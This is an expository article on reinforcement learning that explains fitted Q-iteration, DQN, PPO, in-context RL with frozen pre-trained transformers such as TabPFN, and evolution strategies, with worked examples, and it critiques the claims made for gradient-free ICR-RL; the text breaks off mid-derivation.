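# Gradient-free reinforcement learning by in-context inference with pre-trained transformers

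## Reinforcement learning, gradient updates and in-context learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent might play a video game, steer a simulated robot or choose the advertisement at the top of a web page. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. The agent normally improves because an optimiser repeatedly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Since about 2016, researchers have also tried training a network once, freezing its weights, and having it learn each new task from a record of experience in its input. Both approaches address the same problem and use mostly the same terms.

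### Decision problems and Q-values

The usual formal model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The tuple $(s,a,r,s')$ is one transition, and an episode is a sequence of transitions from start to end. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. States and actions can be discrete, like squares on a board, or continuous, like the angle of a joint.

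A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the agent's aim is a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting by $\pi$ from then on. If the agent knew $Q^*$, the Q-values of the best possible policy, it would have nothing left to work out. It could look up the current state and take the action with the highest value, which is what RL researchers mean by acting greedily.

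What makes $Q^*$ learnable is that it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An agent that has only a rough estimate $Q$ and one observed transition can still compute the right-hand side, and the result is the Bellman target:

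$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If $s'$ ends the episode, the target $y$ is just $r$. Nearly every method that estimates Q-values treats $y$ as the label for the input $(s,a)$, even though $y$ usually includes an estimate.

An example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows what the discount factor does. An agent can move forward or back along a corridor of three squares, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Stepping forward from $s_3$ reaches the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back from $s_1$ also ends the episode, and every move except the one to the goal gives a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0$, only the step to the goal has any value, so an agent in $s_1$ has no reason to prefer either direction. With $\gamma = 1$, going back from $s_2$ is worth as much as going forward, because the agent can still turn round and collect the reward later. With $\gamma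 = 0.9$, later rewards are worth less, so the agent prefers the shortest path.

### Fitted Q-iteration in the corridor

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) turns the Bellman target into an ordinary prediction problem. Ernst and colleagues published it in 2005, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In the version that matters here, the method starts from a fixed set of transitions and an initial guess $Q_0$, usually zero everywhere, and then repeats two steps. First it computes a Bellman target for every stored transition from the previous round's estimate:

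$$y_i^{(k)} = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a')$$

Then it fits a regression model to the pairs of inputs and targets, choosing from some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ the one with the smallest squared error:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_i \big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i^{(k)}\big)^2$$

After enough rounds, the agent acts greedily with respect to the last $Q_k$. The method works with any kind of regression model, including decision trees and neural networks.

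Suppose the corridor dataset holds one copy of each of the six possible moves, the discount is 0.9, and the regression fits its targets exactly. The estimates then change as follows.

| Iteration | Forward from s1 | Forward from s2 | Forward from s3 | Back from s1 | Back from s2 | Back from s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
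| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

In the first iteration, only the move into the goal has a nonzero target. In the second, the move from $s_2$ to $s_3$ has a target of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, because the best action in $s_3$ now has value 1. In the third, the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has a target of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Each iteration carries the reward one step further back from the goal. After iteration 3, a greedy agent moves toward the goal from every square, and after iteration 4 the values stop changing.

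The largest error in the table shrinks from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, then zero, because an exact Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Schiff, Lindenbaum and Efroni (2025), in *ICR-RL*, expect FQI to converge because of this property, provided that the regression is expressive enough and the data is representative. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the first condition realizability, which means that the class $\mathcal{F}$ must contain a function close to $Q^*$. The corridor shows why the data must be representative. If the dataset lacks the single transition into the goal, every target is zero in every round, however good the regression is.

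Q-learning, which predates FQI, applies the same target to one transition at a time as the agent acts. In Murphy's run of Q-learning on this corridor, the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 appear at the end of the first, second and third episodes, so the agent had to reach the goal three times. FQI gets the same values from stored transitions without taking another step, but it takes more computation because it fits a new regression for each step the reward propagates back from the goal.

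### How DQN and PPO use gradients

A table of Q-values works for three squares but is impractical for images. Deep RL replaces the table with a network $Q_w(s,a)$, whose weights $w$ an optimiser adjusts by gradient descent. A loss function $L(w)$ measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the optimiser takes a small step against the gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, with step size $\eta$. Backpropagation computes the gradient. The network first runs forward from input to output, then the chain rule is applied backwards, layer by layer, from the loss to every weight. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so training has to keep them in memory. Schiff and colleagues point out that this memory use grows with the depth of the network and the length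 of its input.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is the best-known value-based method. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it for video games, with the screen image as the state. The agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, so that it keeps exploring, and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q_w$. It stores each transition in a replay memory. For each update, it draws a random batch from the memory, computes Bellman targets and takes a gradient step on the squared difference between target and prediction. Replay lets the agent use a transition in many updates, and random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions.

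In Murphy's account, DQN and FQI differ in how far they train the network before recomputing the targets. FQI with a neural network trains it to the best fit, while DQN takes only a few gradient steps. This takes less computation, but the same weights produce both the prediction and the target, so every step towards the target also moves it. A 2015 version of DQN therefore computes the targets with a frozen older copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates periodically.

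The remedy is a heuristic, and the underlying problem is not just the step size. Value estimates can diverge when a method combines function approximation, targets built from its own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. Murphy illustrates this with Baird's counterexample, an MDP with seven states in which every reward is zero. Setting all the weights to zero would represent the true values perfectly, but a standard update drives the weights to infinity. Gradient descent is not one of the three conditions, and FQI with a flexible regression model meets all of them, so removing the gradients does not by itself prevent divergence.

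DQN also has to find the action with the highest estimated value, both to act and to compute its targets. This is trivial with five joystick moves, but with a continuous range of motor torques it is a separate optimisation problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) avoids this search by training the policy directly. The network $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ outputs action probabilities, and the agent acts for a while with the current weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$. PPO then uses an estimate of each state's value to estimate the advantage $A$ of the action taken there, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Gradient steps make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

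Left alone, this procedure can change the policy so much that the collected data no longer describe it. PPO limits the damage with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid s) / \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)$ and a small constant $c$. For each action it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function forces $\rho$ into the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$. Say a good action had probability 0.5 and $c$ is 0.2. Pushing the probability up improves the objective until it reaches 0.6, and beyond that the objective is flat and the gradient for that action vanishes. After several passes over the batch, PPO collects new experience with the new policy and starts again. Murphy notes that methods of this family provably reach a local optimum for many kinds of policy, where Q-learning with approximation may diverge, but that their gradient estimates can be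 very noisy and progress correspondingly slow.

### Transformers and in-context learning

Using a trained network takes only a forward pass. The frozen models here are usually transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer's input, called the context, is a sequence of tokens. A token is a fragment of text in a language model and might encode one transition in RL. The transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which uses attention to combine information across tokens.

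An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of trained weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens visible to that token, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and gives the token the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats these steps. The trained matrices stay fixed throughout, but the proportions depend on the context, so a network with frozen weights can respond differently to the same question when different examples precede it.

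The matching also takes computation that grows as $N^2$, because each of the $N$ tokens has a query that is compared with up to $N$ keys. A thousand tokens require about a million comparisons per layer, and ten thousand require a hundred million. An agent that keeps adding to its context can store old keys and values and compute only the newest token's query. The computation at step $t$ is then proportional to $t$, but Murphy calculates that the total for a trajectory of $T$ steps is still on the order of $T^2$.

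In in-context learning, a network learns a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. Given pairs $(x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_n,y_n)$ and a new input $x$, it predicts the corresponding $y$. Schiff and colleagues write this as a mapping $\hat{y}(\mathcal{D}, x)$ from a dataset and a query to a prediction. The network thus acts as a regression model, but "fitting" it only means giving it the dataset as input. Since FQI accepts any regression model, a transformer such as TabPFN, pre-trained on synthetic tables, can replace the model that would otherwise need to be trained by gradient descent.

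### In-context reinforcement learning

In-context RL uses the agent's own experience as the examples and aims to increase reward. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$ that depends on a context $C$ as well as the current state. The simplest choice of $C$ is every observation, action and reward from the task so far, often over several episodes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) contrasts gradient methods, which replace $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$ computed from recent experience, with in-context methods, which keep $\theta$ and change $C$.

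Moeini and colleagues' test for this definition is in-context improvement, which means that an agent's returns in a new task rise as experience accumulates in its context, while its weights stay fixed. Reading a history is not enough to pass, and their survey leaves out many sequence models of behaviour because they show no such improvement.

One objection is that the network may have memorised its training tasks. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) answers this with an experiment by Laskin and colleagues on bandits, decision problems with a single state and several levers of unknown payoff. The agent improved even on new bandits whose best levers were the opposite of those in training. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from results of this kind that the only plausible explanation is some RL process inside the forward pass. The bandit experiment does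 rule out plain memorisation, but "only plausible" is too strong a claim about rising returns in general. For early systems that coped only with tasks close to their training tasks, Moeini and colleagues report a more mundane hypothesis, that the network identifies which training task the new one resembles and acts as it would have acted there. Later proofs establish that transformers can run RL algorithms, but not that a particular trained network does.

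Run and Ding propose a sharper check, which holds the current observation fixed and swaps the context for another valid one. The agent's actions must change in the direction that the new evidence supports, and the new actions must get more reward in the task that the new context describes.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., 2026) shows why such controls are needed. The researchers gave language models their own past attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks, each with its reward. Performance rose over the episodes, as the standard test requires, but it rose almost as much when the rewards were inverted, replaced with random numbers or left out. In a stricter comparison, six models saw identical past attempts with only the rewards altered, across 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem. The context helped in 147 of these pairings, and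 true rewards beat both inverted and random ones in only 14. These were general-purpose language models that had not been meta-trained, that is, trained with gradient updates on many RL tasks so that they could learn new ones in context.

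## The case for replacing gradient updates with inference

Schiff and colleagues motivate ICR-RL by arguing that the deep RL algorithms DQN and PPO need precise tuning and can diverge without it, and that backpropagation uses a lot of memory and computation. In their slides for the 2026 ICML conference, they add that backpropagation makes agents slow to adapt to new environments. They give no measurements to support these claims. Other researchers have measured the need for tuning and the instability in detail, and both problems are real, but it is less clear whether gradients cause them.

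### Hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the step size or the exploration rate. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 3 hyperparameters for tabular Q-learning, 16 for DQN, 24 for PPO and 41 for DreamerV3 (2023). These counts exclude the network's architecture.

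A long list of settings would be harmless if one choice worked everywhere, so Adkins and colleagues measure how far that is from true. They rescale scores so that tasks are comparable and write $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the average score in environment $e$ with settings $h$. The sensitivity of an algorithm over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ is then

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

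The first term is the score after tuning separately for each environment. The second is the best score from using the same settings in every environment, so $\Phi$ is zero if the same settings are best everywhere.

They applied this to PPO and six variants on five simulated robots, trying 625 combinations of four hyperparameters with 200 runs each, more than 4.3 million runs in all. The variants rescale PPO's observations, value targets or advantages, which other researchers had suggested makes tuning easier. None of the six both raised performance and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters. The three that rescale advantages raised performance but also raised sensitivity. PPO's best settings differed a lot between robots, even though the tasks were all of one kind. For example, the best weight for the term that rewards random behaviour was 0.1 for a two-legged walker and 0.001 for a one-legged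 hopper.

The largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), trained 162,864 policies on fixed datasets with ten algorithms. In 92% of the pairings of an algorithm with a dataset, changing the hyperparameters changed the score more than changing the random seed did. Among the best quarter of configurations, though, the two effects were about equal, so good settings are not isolated points. Omi and colleagues also set new defaults to the median of each hyperparameter over the best trials in other environments. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the policy that produced the data, the old defaults scored 0.47 in new environments, the median defaults 0.70 and full tuning 0.93. The median defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of tuning without any tuning on the new task.

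ICR-RL has no step size, target-network schedule or network layout to tune. It still has an exploration schedule, a context budget, a return threshold for admitting episodes and a number of FQI iterations, and Schiff and colleagues find that these settings significantly affect how well it learns. They started exploration at a rate of 0.95 in one task and 0.7 in the other two, and wrote a different shaped reward for each task. Having fewer settings reduces the compute needed to search over them, but it doesn't show that the method is less sensitive to them. Testing that would require a measure like $\Phi$, which they do not report.

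### Instability

RL researchers call the three conditions behind Baird's counterexample the deadly triad, and the use of an agent's own estimates in its targets bootstrapping. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured how prone the triad is to cause divergence in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

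Soft divergence is common, but gradient-based remedies already remove much of it. It occurred in 61% of runs with basic Q-learning, in which one network supplies both predictions and targets, and in about 10% with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and an older copy evaluates it. With basic Q-learning, increasing the number of consecutive observed rewards in the target from one to ten cut the rate from 94% to 21%. No run diverged without limit, and estimates above a million often came back down, although agents with impossible value estimates tended to play worse.

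Removing the gradients does not remove the rest. A two-state example that van Hasselt and colleagues take from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how FQI can still diverge. In a simplified form, state $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, which leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The model has one weight $w$ and estimates the values as $w$ for $s_1$ and $2w$ for $s_2$, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. Suppose the dataset holds both transitions equally often and each round finds the exact least-squares fit. Both targets are $2\gamma w_{k-1}$, and the new weight minimises

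$$(w - 2\gamma w_{k-1})^2 + (2w - 2\gamma w_{k-1})^2$$

The solution is $w_k = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\, w_{k-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight grows by 8% per round, so a starting value of 1 becomes about 2,200 after a hundred rounds. This happens even though the data covers every state, the model can represent the true value function, and the method uses no gradient steps.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states the general result that the policy-evaluation version of FQI, which estimates the values of a given policy, can diverge even with infinite data, exact regression and a model class that contains the right answer. The class needs to satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that it contains the exact Bellman update of every function in it. This requirement is awkward because a richer class can violate it more than a smaller one. Van Hasselt and colleagues found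 that soft divergence under basic Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones, although they had expected larger networks to be more stable.

Some regression models, such as nearest-neighbour models, are safe for a different reason. They predict a weighted average of stored values, so when those values change, no prediction can change by more than the largest change. The discount factor then shrinks the changes from one iteration to the next, so the estimates cannot diverge, though they may still be inaccurate between the stored points. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) builds its results on this property, but a transformer's predictions are not guaranteed to have it. The experiments of Schiff and colleagues also give cause for concern. ICR-RL did best on the MountainCar task with 10 iterations and got markedly worse with more, although FQI theory suggests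 roughly 100 at a discount of 0.99.

A frozen regression model is also subject to the overestimation bias that double Q-learning was designed to reduce. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) traces this bias to the maximum in the Bellman target. If two actions are both worth 0 and their independent estimates are equally likely to be 1 or −1, the larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average (before discounting). FQI takes the same maximum whenever it estimates the best policy's values, whatever model does the regression.

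Even perfect targets may not be enough for neural-network FQI to learn good policies reliably. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns from simulated episodes, and then replaced the learned simulator with the true equations. Policies improved a great deal, but only 28% of iterations produced one that balanced the pole reliably. Retraining on identical targets with different seeds still gave very different policies. They attribute this to many jumps in the true Q-function, which a network fitted to samples of it averages across. If the jumps come from the task itself, as they believe, they would be a problem for in-context regression too.

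Freezing the model removes the randomness that comes from initial weights and the order of updates, but performance still depends on luck in exploration. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran identically configured agents 100 times and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance. The gap averaged 29% of the possible score range for PPO on 21 control tasks and 17% for DQN on five Atari games, compared with at most 5% in their supervised-learning tests. These measurements don't show how much each source of randomness contributes.

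### Memory and speed of adaptation

The memory argument is correct for large networks. Unlike backpropagation, inference can discard one layer's results once it has computed the next. Training also stores a gradient for each weight and, with the common optimiser Adam, two running averages. But the networks that RL researchers train for simple control tasks are tiny. The PPO networks of Adkins and colleagues have two hidden layers of 256 units, so a batch of 64 examples produces 32,768 intermediate values in those layers, which take up about 130 kilobytes. TabPFN is far larger, and Schiff and colleagues ran it on an A100, a data-centre processor. Backpropagation isn't a serious burden for the agents that ICR-RL competes with, though it would be if they had to train a transformer of TabPFN's size on each task.

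Slow adaptation is also hard to attribute to gradients, because gradient methods differ so much in how quickly they learn. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, PPO's median performance over 10 million steps averaged 29% of the maximum score. TD-MPC, which is also trained by gradient descent but learns a model of the environment and plans with it, averaged 40% over 500,000 steps, a twentieth as many.

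Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TabQL* that a new transition affects an in-context method's predictions as soon as it enters the context, which gives these methods a way to adapt quickly. ICR-RL gives up part of this advantage because it adds an episode to the context only if its return beats the 95th percentile of earlier returns. Schiff and colleagues found that ICR-RL performed about as well as DQN and better than PPO over 250 episodes on three classic control tasks. The lead over PPO is weak evidence about speed in general, because their PPO collected 2,048 steps between updates and so had at most 24 rounds of updates in 250 MountainCar episodes of up to 200 steps each.

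### What has to be differentiable

The first version of the ICR-RL paper, published in September 2025 under the name TabPFN-RL, made the stronger claim that methods such as DQN and PPO cannot be applied where components are non-differentiable or discrete. A component is non-differentiable when a small change in its input can make its output jump, as with the rules of a board game or a reward that is either 0 or 1. If this were true, it would be the most important argument, because many real tasks contain such components.

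The policy gradient shows why it is mostly false. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, with return $G(\tau)$. Its probability under the policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent wants to increase the expected return $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$. The return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

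$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting probability and the transition probabilities do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\, G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

This is the score-function form of the policy gradient. The environment enters the formula only through sampled trajectories, and the reward enters only as a number. No term contains a derivative with respect to an action. The agent only needs to differentiate its network's log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights.

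For example, an agent chooses between two levers and pulls the left one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$, so the formula gives $p \times 1 \times (1-p)$ for the left lever and 0 for the right. The total, $p(1-p)$, equals the derivative of the expected reward $p$, so the gradient is exact on average even though the levers are discrete and the agent cannot inspect the machine that produces the reward.

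PPO works the same way, but with advantages in place of returns. DQN differentiates its predicted Q-value with respect to the weights and treats the target as a constant. It first succeeded on Atari games, where the actions were discrete joystick moves and it never differentiated the game programs. Some continuous-control algorithms do differentiate with respect to the action, but usually through a network the agent has learned. The main drawback of a black-box environment is noise, because the agent must estimate from samples what it could have computed directly from the environment's derivatives.

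PPO has an advantage over ICR-RL because it handles both discrete and continuous actions. ICR-RL chooses an action by querying the model with every possible one, so it needs a finite list of actions. All three of its test tasks have discrete actions.

The introduction of the later version, ICR-RL, no longer makes the claim. The part that remains concerns policies that contain hard decisions, programs or external calls. For example, a thermostat policy might turn the heating on below $x$ degrees and have to learn $x$. When the temperature is 17 degrees, moving $x$ from 19 to 19.1 doesn't change the action, so the derivative is zero. Lowering $x$ past 17 flips the action, but the derivative is zero for every $x$ above 17 and so doesn't indicate the change. A learned parameter inside an if-statement has the same problem, as does one that acts only through a service whose internals the developer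 cannot see.

Even in these cases, the agent can often still use the score function by drawing $x$ from a normal distribution and learning the mean, which in effect makes $x$ an action. Evolution strategies extend this idea to all the parameters of a policy. ICR-RL has no particular advantage here, because it replaces the policy with a Q-function and does not tune the program.

### Where the gradients enter

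"Gradient-free" can mean that a method never uses backpropagation, or only that it doesn't use it while learning the task at hand. The table distinguishes these meanings.

| Method | Gradient training beforehand | Backpropagation during the task | What changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | None | No | Policy weights |
| Nearest-neighbour Q-learning | None | No | Stored Q-values |
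| RL² | On RL tasks | No | State of a recurrent network |
| Algorithm Distillation | On histories of RL agents learning | No | Context |
| OmniRL | On randomly generated MDPs | No | Context |
| ICR-RL | On synthetic tables | No | Context and its Q-value labels |
| TabQL | On synthetic tables | Yes | Context and DQN weights |
| DQN, PPO | None | Yes | Network weights |

TabQL still depends on gradient updates, although Liu and colleagues describe it as replacing DQN's network with a tabular foundation model. The frozen model chooses the actions after a warm-up period, but its context consists of Q-values predicted by a DQN, which the algorithm keeps updating by gradient descent at every step. TabQL thus keeps DQN's hyperparameters and adds a warm-up length and a context size.

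RL², Algorithm Distillation and OmniRL still use gradient updates at an earlier training stage, where much of the difficulty remains. RL² used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, for meta-training, which required tuning and involved noisy gradients. Users of the trained model avoid these problems as long as the new task resembles the training tasks. ICR-RL avoids RL training altogether, and the gradient training it relies on is ordinary supervised learning.

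The comparison table in Schiff and colleagues' paper blurs these distinctions. It marks OmniRL as gradient-free but not RL² or Algorithm Distillation, although all three are meta-trained by gradient descent and then keep their weights frozen. The paper's own text describes both RL² and Algorithm Distillation as adapting without gradient updates. If "gradient-free" means no gradient updates during the task itself, all three methods qualify. If it means no gradient training at any stage, none of them does, and neither does ICR-RL, because TabPFN was trained by gradient descent. Schiff and colleagues object that RL² and Algorithm Distillation are limited to environments like those in training, but that doesn't explain the missing marks, because the table has a separate column for generalising to new environments.

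The table also leaves out nearest-neighbour Q-learning, which the paper discusses elsewhere. That method uses no gradients or pre-training, accepts continuous states, learns online and can start on any new environment, so it also has the combination of properties that Schiff and colleagues call unique to ICR-RL. When they ran a nearest-neighbour model inside their framework, TabPFN clearly beat it. Since neither model used gradients during the task, the improvement must have come from better regression.

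## Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) improve a policy by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that earned more reward. Ingo Rechenberg's original version of 1965 compared one parent with one altered copy and kept the better of the two. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, brought the method to deep RL with a version that combines many altered copies into one update. Each round has four steps:

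1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_N$, each with one standard normal number per weight.
2. For each vector, run a full episode with the weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, and record the return $G_i$.
3. Multiply each noise vector by its return, average the results and divide by $\sigma$.
4. Move the weights by a step of size $\eta$ in that direction:

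$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\, \epsilon_i$$

### Why the update follows a gradient

The objective behind this update is the average return of all the policies in a cloud around $\theta$:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[G(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

This is a blurred version of the original objective. A perturbed weight vector $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$ has a normal density centred on $\theta$, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $\theta$ is $(\theta' - \theta)/\sigma^2 = \epsilon/\sigma$. The log-derivative step that produced the policy gradient then gives

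$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[G(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\, \epsilon\big]$$

Step 3 estimates this expectation from $N$ samples. The only derivative needed is that of the noise density, which has a simple formula, so ES does not have to backpropagate through the policy or the environment. ES still performs gradient ascent, but it estimates the gradient from returns alone.

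PPO randomises every action, while ES perturbs the weights once per episode. Salimans and colleagues argue that this favours ES in long episodes. If no single action has much influence on the return, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the variance of the ES estimate doesn't depend on the number of steps. Policy-gradient methods can reduce their variance with discounting and value estimates, but these introduce some bias.

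### One update by hand

Suppose a policy has two weights, currently $(1, 2)$, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$. Four episodes give these returns:

| Noise | Weights tried | Return | Return × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 2.05) | 12 | (12, 6) |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 1.95) | 8 | (−8, −4) |
| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 1.9) | 9 | (4.5, −9) |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 2.1) | 11 | (−5.5, 11) |

The last column adds up to $(3, 4)$. Dividing by 4 and then by 0.1 gives a gradient estimate of $(7.5, 10)$, and the new weights are $(1.075, 2.1)$.

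The returns in this example come from the function $10 + 12(\theta_1 - 1) + 16(\theta_2 - 2)$, whose true gradient is $(12, 16)$. The estimate points in the same direction and is 62.5% as long. The new policy has a return of 12.5, better than any of the four policies that ES tried. The direction is exact only because the noise vectors are at right angles, which randomly drawn vectors rarely are.

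### Mirrored pairs, ranks and shared seeds

The noise vectors in the example come in pairs with opposite signs. This is called antithetic, or mirrored, sampling, and it cancels whatever the two returns in a pair have in common, so adding 100 to all four returns would not change the estimate. Without mirroring, the common part may not cancel. The first and third rows alone give an estimate of $(82.5, -15)$, which would push the second weight the wrong way because the shared return of about 10 outweighs the differences.

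Salimans and colleagues also replaced returns with their ranks. The returns 12, 8, 9 and 11 might become 0.5, −0.5, −0.17 and 0.17. If the best policy had scored 1,200 by chance, it would still get 0.5, so one outlier cannot dominate the update. They found that using ranks made ES less likely to get stuck in local optima early in training.

Shared random seeds make the method easy to spread over many machines. Every worker knows the others' seeds and can regenerate their noise, so each worker only has to send its return, a single number. All the workers then compute the same update. For a network with a million weights, a worker in a gradient method might have to send four megabytes per update, compared with four bytes here.

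### Atari and simulated robots in 2017

With this scheme, Salimans and colleagues taught a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. The same task took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, on par with RL methods of the time.

On 51 Atari games, ES scored higher than the published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method, on 23 games and lower on 28. A3C had trained for a day per game, while ES took about an hour per game on 720 cores. The differences on individual games were often very large. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo to A3C's 106, and 9.5 on Breakout to A3C's 552. ES used a billion frames per game and A3C used 320 million, but ES needed about the same amount of neural-network computation because it has no backward pass and no value network.

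On six MuJoCo tasks, the baseline was TRPO's performance after 5 million steps. To match it, ES needed 0.3 times as many steps on Swimmer but 7.9 times as many on Walker2d. ES saved time by running many simulations at once, but it used more data on the harder tasks. This tradeoff is worthwhile when simulations take little compute, but not when the data must come from a physical robot.

One set of hyperparameters worked for all the Atari games, but with a standard Atari network, many perturbed policies chose the same action whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using statistics from a fixed batch of inputs. For the hopping and swimming robots, they divided each continuous action into 10 bins, because small weight changes otherwise altered the behaviour too little.

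### Noise and the number of weights

Every weight that receives noise adds noise to the estimate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact amount for a return that is locally linear in $d$ weights. With $N$ mirrored pairs and a true gradient $g$, the estimate $\hat g$ has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\, \|g\|^2$$

For two weights and two pairs, the factor is 1.5, so a typical error is larger than the gradient. With a billion weights and 30 pairs, the error is about 5,800 times as long as the gradient. To keep the relative error constant, the population would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

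Salimans and colleagues reply that the number of weights can be much larger than the effective dimension of the problem. Giving a linear model every input twice doubles the number of weights without making the task harder, and ES behaves as before once the noise and step size are scaled to match. They got slightly better Atari results with a larger network than with a smaller one.

A rough calculation makes the reply more precise. Suppose ES standardises the returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and updates the weights by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i Z_i \epsilon_i$, where $Z_i$ is the standardised return. The update then moves about $\eta$ along the gradient and has a random component of variance $\eta^2/N$ in every other direction. Let $\kappa_j$ be the curvature in direction $j$, meaning how sharply the return falls away on both sides. The expected change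 in return is roughly

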